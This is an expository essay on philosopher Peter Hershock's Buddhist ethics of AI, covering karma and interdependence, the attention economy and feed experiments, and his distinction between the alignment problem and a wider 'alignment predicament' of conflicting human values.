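# Peter D. Hershock's Buddhist ethics of intelligent technology

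## Who is Peter Hershock, and which Buddhist ideas does he use?

Peter D. Hershock (born 1955) is a philosopher who draws on Buddhist thought to write about technology, education and social justice. Since the late 1990s he has argued that communications media change what people attend to and what they want, and he later extended the argument to artificial intelligence. He calls his subject "intelligent technology", meaning the system of AI, big data and constant connection, together with the human habits bound up in it. He thinks this system amplifies human values and the conflicts among them, and will cause harm long before any superintelligent machine exists. The Buddhist ideas he uses are old, but he interprets several of them in his own way.

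Hershock earned his doctorate in Asian and comparative philosophy at the University of Hawai'i. He was already a practising Buddhist by then, having begun under a Korean Zen teacher in 1978, according to AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*. The interview also traces his interest in media to a stay in Bali in the mid-1980s, where children could talk about the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the Mahābhārata or other stories from their own Hindu tradition. He came to see media technology as colonising consciousness, as earlier empires had taken land and labour.

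Hershock has spent much of his career at the East-West Center in Honolulu, where he ran the Asian Studies Development Program. According to the Center's page about him, the programme trains American college teachers and helps their institutions bring the study of Asian cultures into ordinary undergraduate courses. He also helped launch the Center's Humane Artificial Intelligence initiative, on the social effects and ethics of new technologies. He is no longer director. The biography printed with *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity*, his talk for a 2026 conference at American University, lists him as an Adjunct Senior Fellow of the Center and as author or editor of more than fifteen books.

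Hershock's books show a fairly consistent concern with technology and attention. The first part of *Reinventing the Wheel* (1999), a book on Buddhism and the information age, is headed "From Controlling Circumstances to Colonizing Consciousness". Graham (2000) called the book a long and subjective argument for community, built on the premise that technology has taken attention people once gave to one another. *Valuing Diversity* (2012) separates diversity from mere variety and has a chapter on the "emerging attention economy", in which firms earn money by capturing attention. Hershock began his next large project on a fellowship in China in 2017–18, where he was alarmed by how quickly people took up smartphones and social media.

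That project became *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), a book in nine chapters. The early chapters present Buddhism as a "philosophical repertoire," give a short history of AI, and then discuss the present technological upheaval and "total attention capture," which Hershock sees as a future to avoid. The middle chapters discuss Confucian conduct and Socratic reasoning alongside Buddhist ideas of consciousness, and the last two propose changing course in data governance and education. *Consciousness Mattering* (2023) sets out the theory of mind behind the rest of this work.

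### Interdependence, karma and duḥkha

Hershock starts from the Buddhist teaching that all things arise interdependently. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), he adopts what he calls a strong interpretation of this teaching, in which relations are more basic than the things they relate, and an individual thing is an abstraction from relations already under way. On The Good Robot Podcast, he explained that he asks students whether parents or children come first. Everyone says parents, but nobody is a parent until there is a child. He added that he is a different human being with each of his two sons, since each brings out a different father in him. He also said that if you took away someone's family, friends, natural surroundings, gravity and the sun, nothing would be left.

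The example proves less than Hershock wants it to. It shows that "parent" names one side of a relation, but the person who became a parent existed beforehand and would have existed without the child. People also need the sun to survive, but depending on something is weaker than being made of relations. The weaker claim of dependence is enough for most of what Hershock says about technology. If people's wants and habits form in their dealings with one another and with their surroundings, a system that changes those dealings will change the people too.

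Karma is the second premise. Hershock holds that lasting patterns of values, intentions and actions bring about matching patterns of outcomes and opportunities. This working definition leaves out rebirth, though some traditions use karma to explain why a person has a fortunate or unfortunate one. In a Harvard lecture, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy* (2020), he used marriage as an example. Doing the right thing may not change how a spouse feels if the intention behind it is wrong, because values, intentions and actions all have to fit together. *Valuing Intelligence*, his lecture handout for the University of Hong Kong, adds that such patterns can play out personally, institutionally or technologically. He can therefore speak of the karma of a technology, meaning the values people have built into it and the kinds of life that follow when millions act on those values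 every day.

Karma in this sense feeds back on itself. Hershock's usual example is wanting. To get better at getting what they want, people have to get better at wanting. Since wanting something means feeling a lack of it, they get better at it only if nothing they get satisfies them for long. The pursuit of control works the same way, because it depends on seeing one's situation as always needing more control. Hershock does not condemn all desire. A teacher who wants her students to surpass her must keep learning to reach more kinds of student, and that desire improves her. Buddhist texts call craving that compels *taṇhā* and the desire that drives practice *chanda*. But the claim that wanting feeds on itself is psychological, and the definition of wanting cannot establish it, since thirsty people drink and then stop. Whether shopping or scrolling works like thirst or like craving is an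 empirical question.

The third term, *duḥkha*, is usually translated as "suffering". Hershock translates it as "conflict, trouble, and suffering" and says it is a distortion of relations brought about by our own karma, not by chance, destiny or the play of natural laws. Taken at face value, this is hard to believe of an infant with an inherited disease or a village under a landslide, and it comes close to blaming them. In the interview with AI & Faith, he stresses that responsibility is collective as well as individual, so "our own" karma can be a whole society's. This makes the claim easier to accept for war and poverty, but helps much less with the landslide. The claim is most plausible for harms that come from things people design, pay for and choose to use, which are the harms he mostly writes about.

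In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025), Hershock names three commitments that he says all Buddhist traditions share: ending the suffering of all sentient beings, seeing all things as interdependent and without a fixed nature, and recognising that karma, rather than fate or chance, determines what people experience. He told The Good Robot Podcast that individual Buddhists then develop their own views, depending on their understanding and practice. The priority of relations over things is one such view, and other Buddhists might not accept it. Some Buddhist analyses break a person down into a stream of momentary physical and mental elements, and on some readings those elements are what is real. The later Madhyamaka or "middle way" school holds that no phenomenon has an intrinsic identity, which would seem to apply to relations as much as to things.

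### Tools and technologies

Hershock's writing on AI relies heavily on a distinction between tools and technologies, which he draws from interdependence. *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology* (2020) describes a tool as something with a location and a task. People can judge a tool by how well it does its task, and they can put it down, which he calls having "exit rights". A technology is a system of material and conceptual practices that carries values and changes how people relate to the world and to each other. People take part in a technology much as species take part in an ecosystem, which they jointly produce and which then shapes them.

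For Hershock, a smartphone is a tool, while communications technology includes the making and marketing of smartphones and the changes they have brought to how people keep in touch with family and friends. Someone who throws their phone away still lives among people who arrange meetings by phone and expect an answer within the hour. Hershock's view is that technologies change whether and why people do things as well as how they do them, so listing a technology's useful functions is not enough to judge whether it is good.

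Hershock's harder example is guns. Advocates of gun rights say that guns don't kill, people do. He calls this sleight of hand because it fixes attention on the final step, one person using one tool. On that view the remedies are technical, such as a biometric lock that lets only the registered owner fire. He says weapons technology magnifies the intention to do harm and makes it seem valuable to harm others from as far away as possible. In his account, it also changes what attack and defence mean, in a violent household as much as between rival states. A mass shooting requires a gun, but Hershock sees it as the culmination of a distorted pattern of relations in which killing at a distance has come to look like a reasonable way out.

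Hershock does not deny that a biometric lock would save some children who find a loaded pistol. He argues that the lock does not change people's readiness to harm at a distance. He supports this causal claim about societies with description, but a comparison of places with many guns and places with few would be more useful.

The line between tools and technologies has also moved. In 2020 Hershock wrote that people can always opt out of using a tool, however essential it seems, and he counted even electricity grids as tools. But *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a later essay by the Buddhism & AI Initiative that draws on his scholarship, says that a tool such as the smartphone can become practically impossible to do without, and that exit rights from technologies are "at best minimal". The difference then looks like one of degree. Hershock's broad definition of technology makes the line even harder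 to draw, since his 2020 paper says that marriage and systems of investment work technologically too. It seems better to apply both terms to the same phone, "tool" when asking whether it works and "technology" when asking what becomes of people who live with it. A regulator could usefully ask both questions.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Hershock considers intelligent technology a special case because it adapts, whereas earlier technologies passively conducted human intentions. He defines intelligence as "adaptive conduct". Adaptation means changing while persisting in a changing environment. He traces "conduct" to the Latin *conducere*, to bring together, so intelligence always involves some give and take between the one who acts and what is acted upon. The definition covers learning and the pursuit of goals but does not require self-awareness, so machines can be intelligent without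 qualification.

Hershock thinks living intelligence is distinctive because it is mortal. Organisms have had to adapt under threat of death, and in doing so have come to value some things and avoid others. He argued in 2020 that a learning algorithm risks only being wrong, and can learn from its mistakes while people suffer the consequences.

Adaptive conduct can occur without awareness, so Hershock needs a separate account of consciousness. In the early Buddhist description, consciousness arises when a sense organ meets a sensed environment. Hershock rephrases this as "coherent differentiation", meaning that a sensing being and a sensed world become distinct from each other while remaining related, and consciousness is that relation. Visual consciousness, for example, consists of visual relations. He takes the scheme from Chinese versions of Yogācāra, an Indian school that distinguishes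 eight kinds of consciousness. Only one of the eight is subjective self-awareness, so he can say that machines already have some of the others.

His 2024 essay for the website Buddhistdoor, *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, compares the brain to a road. People travelled first, and their travelling produced paths, then roads, railways and airports, which now constrain how people travel. He suggests that conscious activity similarly produced the brain, the body and their environment over evolutionary time, as its "infrastructure". Language and culture are also infrastructure, but immaterial, like traffic regulations.

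Hershock contrasts this picture with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He says that reducing consciousness to brain function "might well be called a Buddhist 'heresy'", because it denies interdependence and a world ordered by karma. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that mindless bits of molecular machinery are the ultimate basis of agency, meaning and consciousness. He concludes that, for the physicalist, consciousness and intentions have no important explanatory role.

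That last step needs more argument. A physicalist who thinks an intention is a brain state will also think that it moves the arm, because brain states move arms. Agency can depend on physical processes and still have effects. The view that consciousness is a side effect that causes nothing is a separate doctrine, and many physicalists reject it.

Hershock also cites studies of meditation that link valued states of consciousness with a "disordering" of established neural networks, including those that help to maintain a narrative sense of self. Other studies he cites found that people's brain activity synchronizes when they collaborate, but not when they compete or merely do the same task at the same time, and that participants' beliefs affect the result. Hershock takes this to show that thoughts and feelings have material effects.

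They very probably do, but the physicalist expects the same findings. If meditating is something a brain does, long practice should change the brain. If a belief is a brain state, changing a belief should alter how that brain responds to a partner's voice and movements, and two people in conversation exchange plenty of ordinary physical signals through which their brains could synchronize. A study would count against physicalism only if it found a change in experience with no change in the brain, and these studies report changes in both.

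The essay also mentions an older finding that physicalists like to cite. An electrode in the brain can raise a patient's hand, and the patient will claim to have meant to raise it. When Hershock describes the case on the podcast, the patient explains that he needed to scratch. Hershock uses the case to illustrate what algorithms do to people. It works well enough for that, but it fits poorly with the comparison to roads. A new road makes some journeys easier but does not by itself make anyone travel, whereas the electrode produces both the movement and the sense of having chosen it.

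A relational account of consciousness need not reject physicalism. Kuhn's (2024) survey of theories, *A landscape of consciousness*, lists relational theories and "embodied and enactive" ones among the varieties of materialism. Buddhist philosophers also disagree about whether materialism is a heresy. In *Buddhist Physicalism?* (2025), Mark Siderits argues that a materialist Buddhism is a reasonable option, though he does not claim it is true. His reviewer in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle accepts that conclusion and thinks materialists can keep more than Siderits allows. The reviewer points out that money is real even though the law of supply and demand can't be translated into physics, and that persons and mental states can be real in the same way. But the reviewer partly shares Hershock's worry, and counts karma, understood as a distinctively ethical kind of causation, among the doctrines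 that are hard to reconcile with materialism.

Hershock may object more to reduction than to matter. The abstract of a scholarly article, *No Attainment, Nothing to Attain* (2024), calls his account "nonreductive" and "nondualist", and questions attempts to reduce everything to experience as well as attempts to reduce everything to physics. A physicalist like the Tricycle reviewer could accept much of this. Such a reader could also accept the premise that matters most for what Hershock says about technology, that people's attention and intentions make a real difference to how their lives go.

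## How does he think the attention economy threatens human agency?

Hershock thinks the firms that dominate the internet take up people's time and also gain the power to shape what they want next. The firms gain this power by recording what people pay attention to and supplying what they seem to want. He calls this the "colonization of consciousness". It works without force, and most people subject to it would say they choose freely.

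### From broadcasting to feeds

Hershock divides the attention economy into two periods. In the first, the Attention Economy 1.0, which began in the mid-nineteenth century, newspapers and later radio and television gathered mass audiences and sold advertisers access to them. Everyone saw the same advertisement for the same mass-produced goods, and advertisers learned little about its effect beyond what people bought. In 1971, the economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity underlying this economy: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

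The internet and the smartphone brought the Attention Economy 2.0, in which the network that delivers a film or a news story also collects data about the person watching or reading it. Users consume goods aimed at them individually and, in doing so, produce the data that trains the systems that target them. Networks also tend towards monopoly because they become more useful with each new member, whereas a place in a hierarchy is worth less as the hierarchy grows, since most members end up further from the top. Large networks absorb their rivals or deprive them of users.

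Hershock's evidence for this concentration dates from the end of the 2010s. In 2020 he wrote that Google and Facebook took 83 per cent of all new online advertising revenue in the world, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent took another 15 per cent. "New" presumably refers to growth, since the two shares leave only 2 per cent for everyone else. In an undated handout for the University of Hong Kong, he put Google and Facebook's share of digital advertising revenue in the United States at 73 per cent. He also listed the seven most valuable companies of 2019 (Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba) and concluded that attention now drives the global economy. The list is weak support for that conclusion, because Apple earned most of its money from devices, Microsoft from software and computing services, and Amazon from retail and computing. But the advertising figures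 do show that a few firms control a very large market, and the rest of his argument depends only on that.

### The argument in five steps

Across Hershock's papers and essays, the argument runs as follows:

1. Captured attention yields data. People talk of "spending" attention as if it were money, but Hershock points out that digital attention also leaves a record of what matters to someone, how they respond to it, and how this changes over time.
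2. The data gives firms and governments "epistemic" powers, or powers to know. They can predict what people will do, believe and desire.
3. The data also gives them "ontic" powers, or powers over what comes to exist. By arranging what people see and rewarding some responses, they can produce habits of thought, speech, emotion and action.
4. Tailored satisfaction replaces effort. If a service meets each desire as it arises, people no longer have to adapt to anything or learn from their mistakes. They settle into comfortable dead ends that Hershock calls "karmic cul-de-sacs".
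5. Someone who cannot direct their attention cannot hold an aim in view for long enough to form a free intention. As Hershock puts it, "without freedom of attention, there is no freedom of intention". Choice then shades into compulsion, and people lose the ability to change course.

The step from predicting behavior to producing it needs the most support. A weather forecaster can predict rain without being able to cause it. But a platform can influence the people whose behavior it predicts, because it also chooses what they see next, and it can record their response and try again. We need evidence to know how much influence this gives it.

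Hershock also sees a political contest, a "New Great Game" in which states and companies, often in partnership, compete for control of attention. The name refers to the Great Game, the nineteenth-century competition between the British and Russian empires for control of Central Asia. His examples include the use of social media to influence the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, and China's trials of a social credit system. The Chinese example fits his theory less well, since a government that can penalise people for a bad record is using coercion.

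### The karmic spiral in one person's feed

Hershock calls the way wanting feeds on itself a "karmic spiral", and a recommendation feed could speed it up.

Suppose a woman who wants to learn the guitar opens a video app to find a lesson. She watches two minutes on basic chords, then watches a clip about a rare 1960s guitar to the end. The app records this and shows her more rare guitars. A month later she can tell one year's model from the next, and her own guitar, which she used to like, seems inferior. As the feed gets better at giving her what she wants, she also gets better at wanting, in that she has more desires and they are more exact. If any clip satisfied her for good, she would close the app, and the company could not show her another advertisement.

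When someone learning an instrument watches lesson clips on an app, her appetite for the next clip is *taṇhā*, and her wish to play well is *chanda*. *Chanda* would lead her to leave the screen and spend half an hour on a chord she keeps getting wrong, and she would learn from her mistakes. On the app, the software adjusts after a bad recommendation, so she has nothing to correct. A really good lesson might even send her off to practise after five minutes, but a company that counted only minutes watched would treat that as a failure.

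Hershock objects to desire when it becomes a constant search for gratification, because people then stop anticipating anything else. He describes desire as attention to a "present absence" and says that it can sharpen intelligence when it comes with an intention to act.

A reader can accept this argument without believing in karma. The guitar example relies only on the ordinary facts that people get used to what they have and that the company earns more when they come back. Without karma, though, the spiral becomes a tendency with many exceptions. The woman might get bored with rare guitars, or buy one and be content with it for years. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Hershock thinks she helps to make the pattern through her own values and actions, whereas a psychologist could trace most of it to the app's design.

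Hershock considers the objection that none of this is new. He accepts that businesses have traded in attention for at least two hundred years, and that magicians, musicians, religious leaders and young people looking for a mate have sought it for much longer. He replies that algorithms do it at a new scale, speed and precision, and that people now live surrounded by systems that observe and stimulate their desires. This reply is fair as far as it goes, since a feed can change in response to one viewer in a way that a television programme could not.

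Collecting precise data about people is still different from having power over them. The Hong Kong handout credits Netflix's recommendation algorithm with earning a billion dollars a year, because it gets subscribers to pick a film within the ninety seconds or so before they would switch to another service. But most of those subscribers had already decided to watch a film, and helping them choose one is very different from changing who they are.

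### What happens when researchers change the feed

Two large field experiments give some idea of how much power a feed has. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants got either X's algorithmic feed or one that showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

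The results depended on which feed people were already using. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who kept the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. On a combined measure of political attitudes, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or wellbeing.

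Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Anyone who followed them would keep seeing their posts after turning the algorithm off. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger desire for control.

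The second experiment tried to improve people's feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds on desktop computers. Over six months around the 2024 American election, a control group kept its usual feeds while the others received one of five alternatives. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from reliable sources with varied politics.

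Across all five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of its average growth in the United States. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

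The data on time spent on the platforms pose a problem for Hershock's argument. If platforms had perfected the capture of attention, replacing their rankings should have reduced use. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but it rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking was evidently not the best available even for holding people's attention.

Effects this small do not support describing what happens inside individual minds as "colonization." Philine Widmer, one of the researchers on the X experiment, accepts that its effects were small by the usual conventions. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, she adds that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. The effects may build up over time or level off. Stray and colleagues think users adjust to a new ranking within about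 three months, so their six-month results are probably close to the full effect on an individual.

The experiments also leave out much of what concerns Hershock. Neither tested whether people could still concentrate on a book or stick to a plan, and neither compared life with feeds to life without them. A small shift in opinion can also matter politically if it affects millions of people before a close election. A platform's owner can change its ranking without telling anyone, and users have no vote on it. "Colonization" describes this unaccountable power better than it describes the average user's state of mind.

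In his essay for Buddhistdoor, Hershock calls algorithms "the computational equivalents of brain electrodes". He is right that people can be sincere but mistaken about why they did something. But an electrode raises a patient's hand regardless of what the patient believes. In the X experiment, the algorithm seems to have shifted the views of Republicans and independents while leaving Democrats' views largely unchanged, so its influence depended on what people already believed.

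### Does giving people what they want take away their agency?

Hershock admits that personalised services will look like a dream come true to anyone who prizes autonomy and independence. A librarian who remembers what a reader enjoyed and sets aside a similar novel does the reader a favour, and a personalised feed can seem to do the same. Hershock needs a way to tell good influence from bad, because he can't object simply that the feed's influence comes from outside the person. On his own view of interdependence, every desire takes shape in relation to other people and things.

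One test he offers is whether the influence leaves people room to change. He worries that algorithms hold people "hostage to their past likes and dislikes". A good librarian, by contrast, sometimes suggests a book the reader would never have picked. Another test, implied by his stress on attention, is whether people can still examine a desire and drop it. By that standard, satisfying desires is harmful only when it happens so quickly and so often that nobody stops to ask whether the desires were worth having.

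He may also overrate how well feeds satisfy people. Stray and colleagues cite earlier research in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they read the political posts the platform recommended. Someone who keeps scrolling through posts that make her miserable is a clearer case of lost agency than someone who enjoys them.

*Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2025), which Hershock co-wrote, tries to describe a better kind of attention. It criticises two common views. Businesses treat attention as a commodity, and liberal critics treat it as something the individual has a right to control. The paper argues that both views leave people's desires unquestioned. In Buddhism, attention is a practice that belongs with others such as right speech, right livelihood and right effort. Right effort involves judging which states of mind to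 encourage and which to let go, whereas mindfulness is popularly understood as noticing everything without judgement.

Bombaerts and colleagues also think users have unknowingly accepted the moral ideal that a good life is easy and that effort or waiting is not worth the trouble. This adds to Hershock's account of craving, since the guitar student may scroll partly because she has come to believe that anything worth having should take only a click.

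Hershock proposes directing attention towards relieving suffering instead. This gives him a standard for judging desires, which an appeal to free choice alone does not. But the ideal is demanding, and a government could hardly impose it on citizens who have other aims. He also needs to explain which kinds of effort are worth keeping, since few people would be better off washing their clothes by hand.

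Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, keeps the language of rights. The philosopher Chomanski (2023) had argued for a right to direct one's attention as one pleases and a right to be free from distractions imposed by others. Fortney thinks these are of little use to someone who cannot control their attention. The *Dhammapada*, an early Buddhist collection of verses, speaks of the "trembling, fickle mind", and Fortney takes this to be the normal human condition. He therefore proposes a third right, to strengthen one's ability to control attention.

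In his more careful statements, Hershock says that the attention economy endangers people's capacity to cultivate free attention. This wording avoids a problem, since if free attention takes training, most people never had it and phones can't have taken it from them. Fortney explains that endangering this capacity would still be a wrong, because apps might push people backwards on a path they have a right to follow.

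The right has a negative side, which forbids serious interference, and a positive side, which calls for support. Here Fortney draws on Buddhaghosa, a Buddhist commentator who listed the faults that make a monastery unsuitable for meditation, including too many chores, poor food and lodging, and a lack of good friends. Fortney compares the right with the right to education, which also requires more than being left alone.

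He does not claim that TikTok or Instagram violates the right to be free from distraction. An app that shows a few short advertisements, as its users expect, would not violate it, but an app that regularly leaves people brooding over outrageous posts for much longer than they had planned would. To show that apps violate the third right, researchers would need to find that they weaken attention over time or prevent people from strengthening it. Fortney cites two writers, Johann Hari and James Williams, who felt that their concentration had declined. Their testimony is a reason to investigate, but it can't establish what caused the decline.

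### Chatbots and agents

Hershock has since extended the argument to generative AI. He says that as these systems get better at anticipating, interpreting and carrying out what people intend, they act as "karmic intermediaries" between a person's intention and its results. He had already noticed the trend in 2020, when he wrote about "do agents" such as Viv, which turned spoken requests into actions. He suggested that such services might one day take over much of parenting, teaching and governing.

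The early steps of the argument apply easily to chatbots. A feed has to infer what people want from what they watch and skip, whereas people tell a chatbot about their plans and worries. A chatbot can also answer a person's objections one by one, which a feed cannot. That may make chatbots more persuasive than feeds, but experiments on feeds can't show by how much.

Hershock makes a stronger claim about effort when he discusses generative AI, which he says is "delinking attention and effort". Suppose a man has hurt a friend and asks a chatbot to write his apology. The letter may be better than one he could have written, but writing it himself would have made him think about what he did. Hershock holds that values, intentions and actions have to fit together, so for him the letter has lost much of its point.

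The claim about captured attention applies less well to AI agents. An agent that books a train journey takes up less of its user's attention than a booking website would. But a company that sells advertising has the same reason as a social media platform to keep the conversation going, whereas one that charges a subscription has some reason to finish the job quickly. If agents do weaken people's freedom of attention, it may be mainly because people stop practising skills that once required concentration.

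Delegation can also free attention for something better. An agent could find the guitar student a teacher, book her lessons and order new strings, leaving her more time to practise. It could also generate the song she hoped to play, in any style she liked, before she had learned a chord.

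## Why does he call AI alignment a predicament rather than a problem?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers, their users or humanity as a whole intend. Hershock thinks the greater danger would remain even if they fully succeeded, because people want conflicting things. In Richard and Hershock's *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (2022), a published conversation, he says the greatest threat from intelligent technology is that it will amplify conflicts among human values, rather than that it will depart from those values.

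### Problems and predicaments

Hershock calls something a problem when people can solve it by finding better means. A leaking roof is a problem because everyone in the house wants it dry and will know when it is fixed. A predicament arises when people become aware of conflicts among their own values, aims and interests. Richard and Hershock explain that people cannot solve a predicament because the conflict prevents them from defining what would count as a solution. They can only "resolve" it, which takes clarity about how the conflict arose and commitment to a less conflicted set of values. Hershock adds that this means changing how people live, why they live that way, and "as whom".

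His standard example is climate change. In his 2020 lecture at Harvard, Hershock said that humanity had known for at least fifty years what burning fossil fuels does to the climate and had failed to stop it. He blamed a conflict among environmental, economic, political and cultural values, rather than a lack of science or engineering. Almost no one wants a hotter planet, but people also want cheap flights and secure jobs.

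The example also shows a weakness in the distinction, because engineering can evidently shrink a predicament by making it cheaper to act on both values. When solar panels were expensive, a household had to choose between low bills and low emissions. Cheap panels have since removed much of that conflict without changing anyone's values. In *Is the AI Future Here?*, an essay he wrote in Shanghai after a 2025 forum, Hershock remarks on how vigorously China has taken up electric cars and rooftop solar.

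The phrase "our own values" also covers both conflicts within a person and conflicts between parties. A woman may want to fly to her sister's wedding and also want to cut her emissions. An oil exporter and a flooded island state are in conflict with each other, and they might settle it by treaty while both keep their values. Hershock's demand that people change who they are suits conflicts within a person better than conflicts between parties.

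### What an obedient machine would amplify

Hershock applied the distinction to AI in a January 2025 essay. He describes the "alignment problem" as the technical problem of ensuring that AI systems deliver what designers and users want. The "alignment predicament" is that human values conflict, and AI systems that predict and shape what people want amplify those conflicts with each round of feedback. He calls AI a "wish-fulfilling mirror" and is concerned about what it reflects.

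At Harvard, Hershock compared the technology to the gift of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Writers on AI safety often use the same story to illustrate a badly worded wish, because Midas didn't mean to include his food and a more careful wish would have excluded it. Hershock is more interested in what Midas wanted, and in whether he would have been any better off if he could make gold only when he chose.

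His 2020 paper on risk suggests a case where the difficulty lies in what people want. It asks whether the efficiency of predictive scoring is worth the harm if algorithms hold people hostage to their own past, or to the past of their relatives and friends. Suppose 1,000 people each ask to borrow $10,000 for a year. Nine hundred have clean records, and 2 per cent of them will fail to repay. The other hundred have defaulted before, and 20 per cent of them will do so again. If defaulters repay nothing and the lender only wants to break even, it must charge each person with a clean record about $204 and each person with an old default $2,500. If it ignores old defaults, it must charge everyone about $395 to cover the 38 loans that fail.

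Most borrowers would like to be rewarded for their reliability, and most would also like a second chance after a bad year. A woman who has always paid her bills saves $191 when the lender uses the records. If an illness then makes her miss payments, the same policy will cost her about $2,100 the next time she borrows.

Better engineering can correct some lending mistakes. In Hershock's own example, a lender that sorts applicants by postcode could use their repayment history instead. A better model might also pick out some of the eighty past defaulters who will repay this time. But it would probably need more data about them, perhaps including their relatives' debts, and many people object to that. An engineer can report that forgetting old defaults costs each reliable borrower $191, but she can't tell the public whether that is too much.

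AI makes the conflict worse by making predictions cheap. If one bank manager remembers an old default, the borrower can try another bank. But when lenders, landlords and employers all buy predictions based on the same records, the default counts against her whenever she applies for a loan, a home or a job, even though nobody decided that it should.

Societies already manage this conflict without the change of heart that Hershock asks for. American law removes most unpaid debts from credit reports after seven years, an ordinary compromise that legislators can revise. Hershock could answer that an algorithm may infer the deleted default from other data, so the compromise will last only if people care enough about second chances to keep defending it.

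### Accident, misuse and structure

Hershock uses Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's (2019) division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. His example of an accident is an algorithm that treats people unfairly because its training data were skewed. More complete data can fix this. His example of misuse is a predatory for-profit college that uses machine learning to find single mothers, recent veterans, immigrants and poor people who are likely to accept a bad student loan. Regulators could respond with stricter rules and industry-wide audits.

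A structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the conditions in which everybody makes decisions, and it can arise even when the tools work and their users mean no harm. Steamships worked as intended, but the trade they made possible helped to replace local subsistence farming with global agribusiness. Hershock notes that this created new risks to food supplies and carried diseases and pests to populations that had no defence against them. He expects greater risks from intelligent technology because it adapts quickly while serving many uncoordinated and conflicting purposes. He describes an exponential "squaring" of the risks but gives no figures.

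This is the basis of his 2020 criticism of AI ethics guidelines. Companies, governments and professional bodies had published dozens of them by then. Nearly all promised "human-centered" AI aligned with human values, without saying which values or what should happen when they clash. They called for systems that were accountable, explainable, robust, safe, fair and respectful of privacy, without acknowledging that people mean different things by privacy. Few addressed mass unemployment, entrenched inequality or political manipulation.

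Hershock calls the goals on the list "technically tractable", meaning that engineers can define them and check whether a system meets them. He does not dismiss these goals, but he objects that a system could meet every one of them and still be something a society should not deploy. The loan model in the example might be accurate, explainable and secure, and would then get what he calls a green light under such a guideline.

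He suspects that corporate and government funding for many of the guidelines contributed to the omissions, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He says that blaming a few "bad apples" would shift attention from the structure back to individual wrongdoers.

The criticism is fair when a document is presented as the whole of AI ethics. Hershock's objection that such documents leave social costs to politicians is less fair, because an elected legislature has a better claim than a company's ethics team to decide how much unemployment a country should accept in return for cheaper services. Legislators have also taken up some of the questions he found missing. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring, however well the software works.

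### The ethical singularity

Hershock thinks unresolved conflicts of value could become permanent. He defines ethics as "the art of human course correction", meaning the use of intelligence to judge aims as well as to reach them. The ethical singularity is the point at which such correction is no longer possible. He compares it to a black hole, because people beyond that point could no more escape their own conflicting values than light can escape the hole.

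He also explains the term mathematically. A singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite, and at the ethical singularity the evaluation of values becomes infinitely important. The two descriptions are compatible only if the importance rises as the opportunity disappears. The East-West Center's *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021), a report on a panel discussion, gives a third version, in which the singularity comes when machines shape people's moral values as well as reflecting them. That condition is much easier to meet, since schools and newspapers shape values too, and people still argue with both.

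The black hole comparison fits one part of his argument. According to general relativity, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the point of no return. Hershock likewise expects people to be comfortable as their options close, because the systems around them will supply what they want. But nothing prevents a society from changing its mind as surely as physics prevents light from escaping a black hole. The experiments on social media feeds found small effects on opinion, and even if effects of that size lasted, they would not come close to trapping people. Hershock himself reports that roughly three-quarters of Americans doubt AI will benefit society overall, which suggests that they can still judge the technology, though they may lack the power to change its course.

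He also allows for a better outcome, in which intelligent technology might push people to deliberate about conflicts of value sooner by making them harder to ignore. In the lending example, the public could debate whether to forget old defaults more sensibly if it learned the cost of doing so than if it had to guess.

The date he gives for the singularity has moved. At Harvard in February 2020 he said it was 10 or 20 years away (2030 to 2040). In 2022 he said it was "perhaps ten to twenty years out" (2032 to 2042). In January 2025 he again said one or two decades, this time for when AI's risks would become realities. A forecast whose date keeps moving back is hard to test, particularly when the forecaster names no sign that would show the date was near. It's better to treat the singularity as a warning about where AI development is heading.

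### Superintelligence, and machines with nobody there

Hershock used to contrast this danger with a more famous one, the arrival of an artificial superintelligence with its own aims. He always said it was prudent to worry about superintelligence, but in 2020 he called it "a long distant worry", and at Harvard he said it might be 50, 200 or 1,000 years away. He told the Harvard audience that aligning AI with human values was "a really good response to the wrong concern". In 2022 he still expected general artificial intelligence to take much longer than the ten to twenty years he gave for the ethical singularity.

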